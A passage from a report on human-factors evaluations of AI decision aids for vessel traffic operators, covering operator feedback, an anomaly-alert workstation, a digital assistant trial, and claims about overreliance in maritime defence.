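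Four operators then tried a workstation that marked an anomaly on a chart and suggested a solution. In a session of about 20 minutes, they saw one grounding and one collision. They liked the idea of an earlier warning but wanted 10 to 15 minutes to act, and the grounding came within two minutes of the start. They also wanted to see what an alert was based on, and suggested adding recordings of the radio calls and a timeline they could use to go back to what the ship was doing before the alert.

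These requests would help an operator check a security flag, because they provide evidence from before the system reached its conclusion. A written reason only repeats the part of the track that the software flagged as suspicious. With a timeline, the operator can also see that the ship slowed at the same place last week.

The operators said their work would become reactive if they waited for alerts before acting. At present, they look for trouble themselves and contact ships before it develops. Waiting for alerts would make errors of omission more likely, since nothing would prompt them to check a ship without one. The operators also asked who would watch their own area while they dealt with an alert from somewhere else.

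*Evaluation of a Digital Assistant Concept for Vessel Traffic Service Operators* (Praetorius, Lundberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the other project, in which researchers tested a digital assistant with four operators who had 6 to 18 years' experience. In simulator sessions of about 90 minutes, the assistant displayed messages, each with a small symbol for the type of event. One message reported that a ship had lost its AIS signal and gave an estimated position. Others suggested an action or offered to contact the ship. The researchers triggered the messages by remote control.

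The operators found the assistant's messages short and relevant, but they appeared on a separate screen and drew attention away from the traffic. The operators asked for messages to appear beside the ship or area concerned, with a history they could look up later. They did not always agree with the suggested actions or understand the reasons for them. They also wanted to ask the assistant questions and give it tasks, because in the simulation it always started the exchange.

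One feature addressed complacency by reminding operators of areas they had not looked at for a while. An operator who was dealing with a ship dragging its anchor decided to ignore a message about an area unchecked for 20 minutes. The reminder came when the operator had little time for it, but withholding reminders during an emergency would leave the other area unwatched for longer. Sending the reminder to a colleague might work better, if one is on duty.

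The operators also distrusted acknowledgements sent by pressing a button, because someone on board can press it without understanding the message. They preferred the radio for urgent contact because they can hear whether the crew has understood. An operator can likewise acknowledge a risk flag without understanding it.

Neither evaluation measured overreliance. For the assistant, the team observed that operators delegated tasks to different degrees, and recorded their eye movements for later analysis. It did not count how often operators accepted wrong advice or missed events that the assistant had not flagged. Three of the four operators in each evaluation had taken part in earlier workshops, which may have made them more favourable to the designs. Four operators are enough to reveal that a message is in the wrong place, but too few to estimate an error rate. For example, if each operator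 received three wrong suggestions and together they accepted two of the 12, the true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 48%.

Jirak and colleagues cite an exploratory study by Swedish researchers Östman, Franke and Svenson (2025) that deals more directly with maritime surveillance. It covers text explanations of anomalies and how people perform at the task.

### Claims about overreliance in maritime defence

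A 2026 report for the Canadian Maritime Security Network covers AI in maritime defence, so its subject is closer to a security watch. Julie Webeck and Francesco Biondi of the University of Windsor based it on existing literature. In *AI at sea*, the university's account of the report, Bona lists studies of working ferries, trials of autonomous ferries, ship-bridge simulations, and interviews with navigators and system designers. These sources mostly concern people who run a ship or design its systems, so they do not directly test whether an operator ashore follows a false threat flag.

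| Claim | Evidence that Bona gives | Application to a security watch |
|---|---|---|
| People who mainly monitor technology lose touch with their surroundings | The literature review | Operators ashore already monitor, but may start to watch alerts instead of traffic |
| Skills erode | The literature review | Plausible, and the Antwerp respondents fear it too |
| Operators trust systems too much or ignore important information | The literature review | Experiments with vessel aids found both misuse and disuse |
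| People react less well when they have to take over in an emergency | Webeck's example of a ship in the Arctic | Limited, because staff ashore do not take over a ship's controls |
| Opponents could manipulate signals without operators noticing | A warning in the report | Direct, since false AIS positions are common |
| The word "intelligence" makes people overestimate AI | Biondi's comment | Possible, and easy to test by changing a product's name |

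Bona does not connect the claims to particular studies. The warning about manipulated signals matters most for security, and its two claims need different evidence. Ship-tracking records show that vessels broadcast false positions. To show that relying on an aid makes operators miss these false positions, researchers would have to insert false tracks into a simulation and compare operators with and without the aid.

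Webeck and Biondi recommend better displays, regular practice of manual and decision-making skills, and clear explanations of how an AI system reaches its conclusions. But explanations may not reduce overreliance, since those that Chan and Nguyen and colleagues tested did not help people resist wrong advice. Staff ashore could practice regularly on recordings with the flags removed, which would also show how well they do without the aid.
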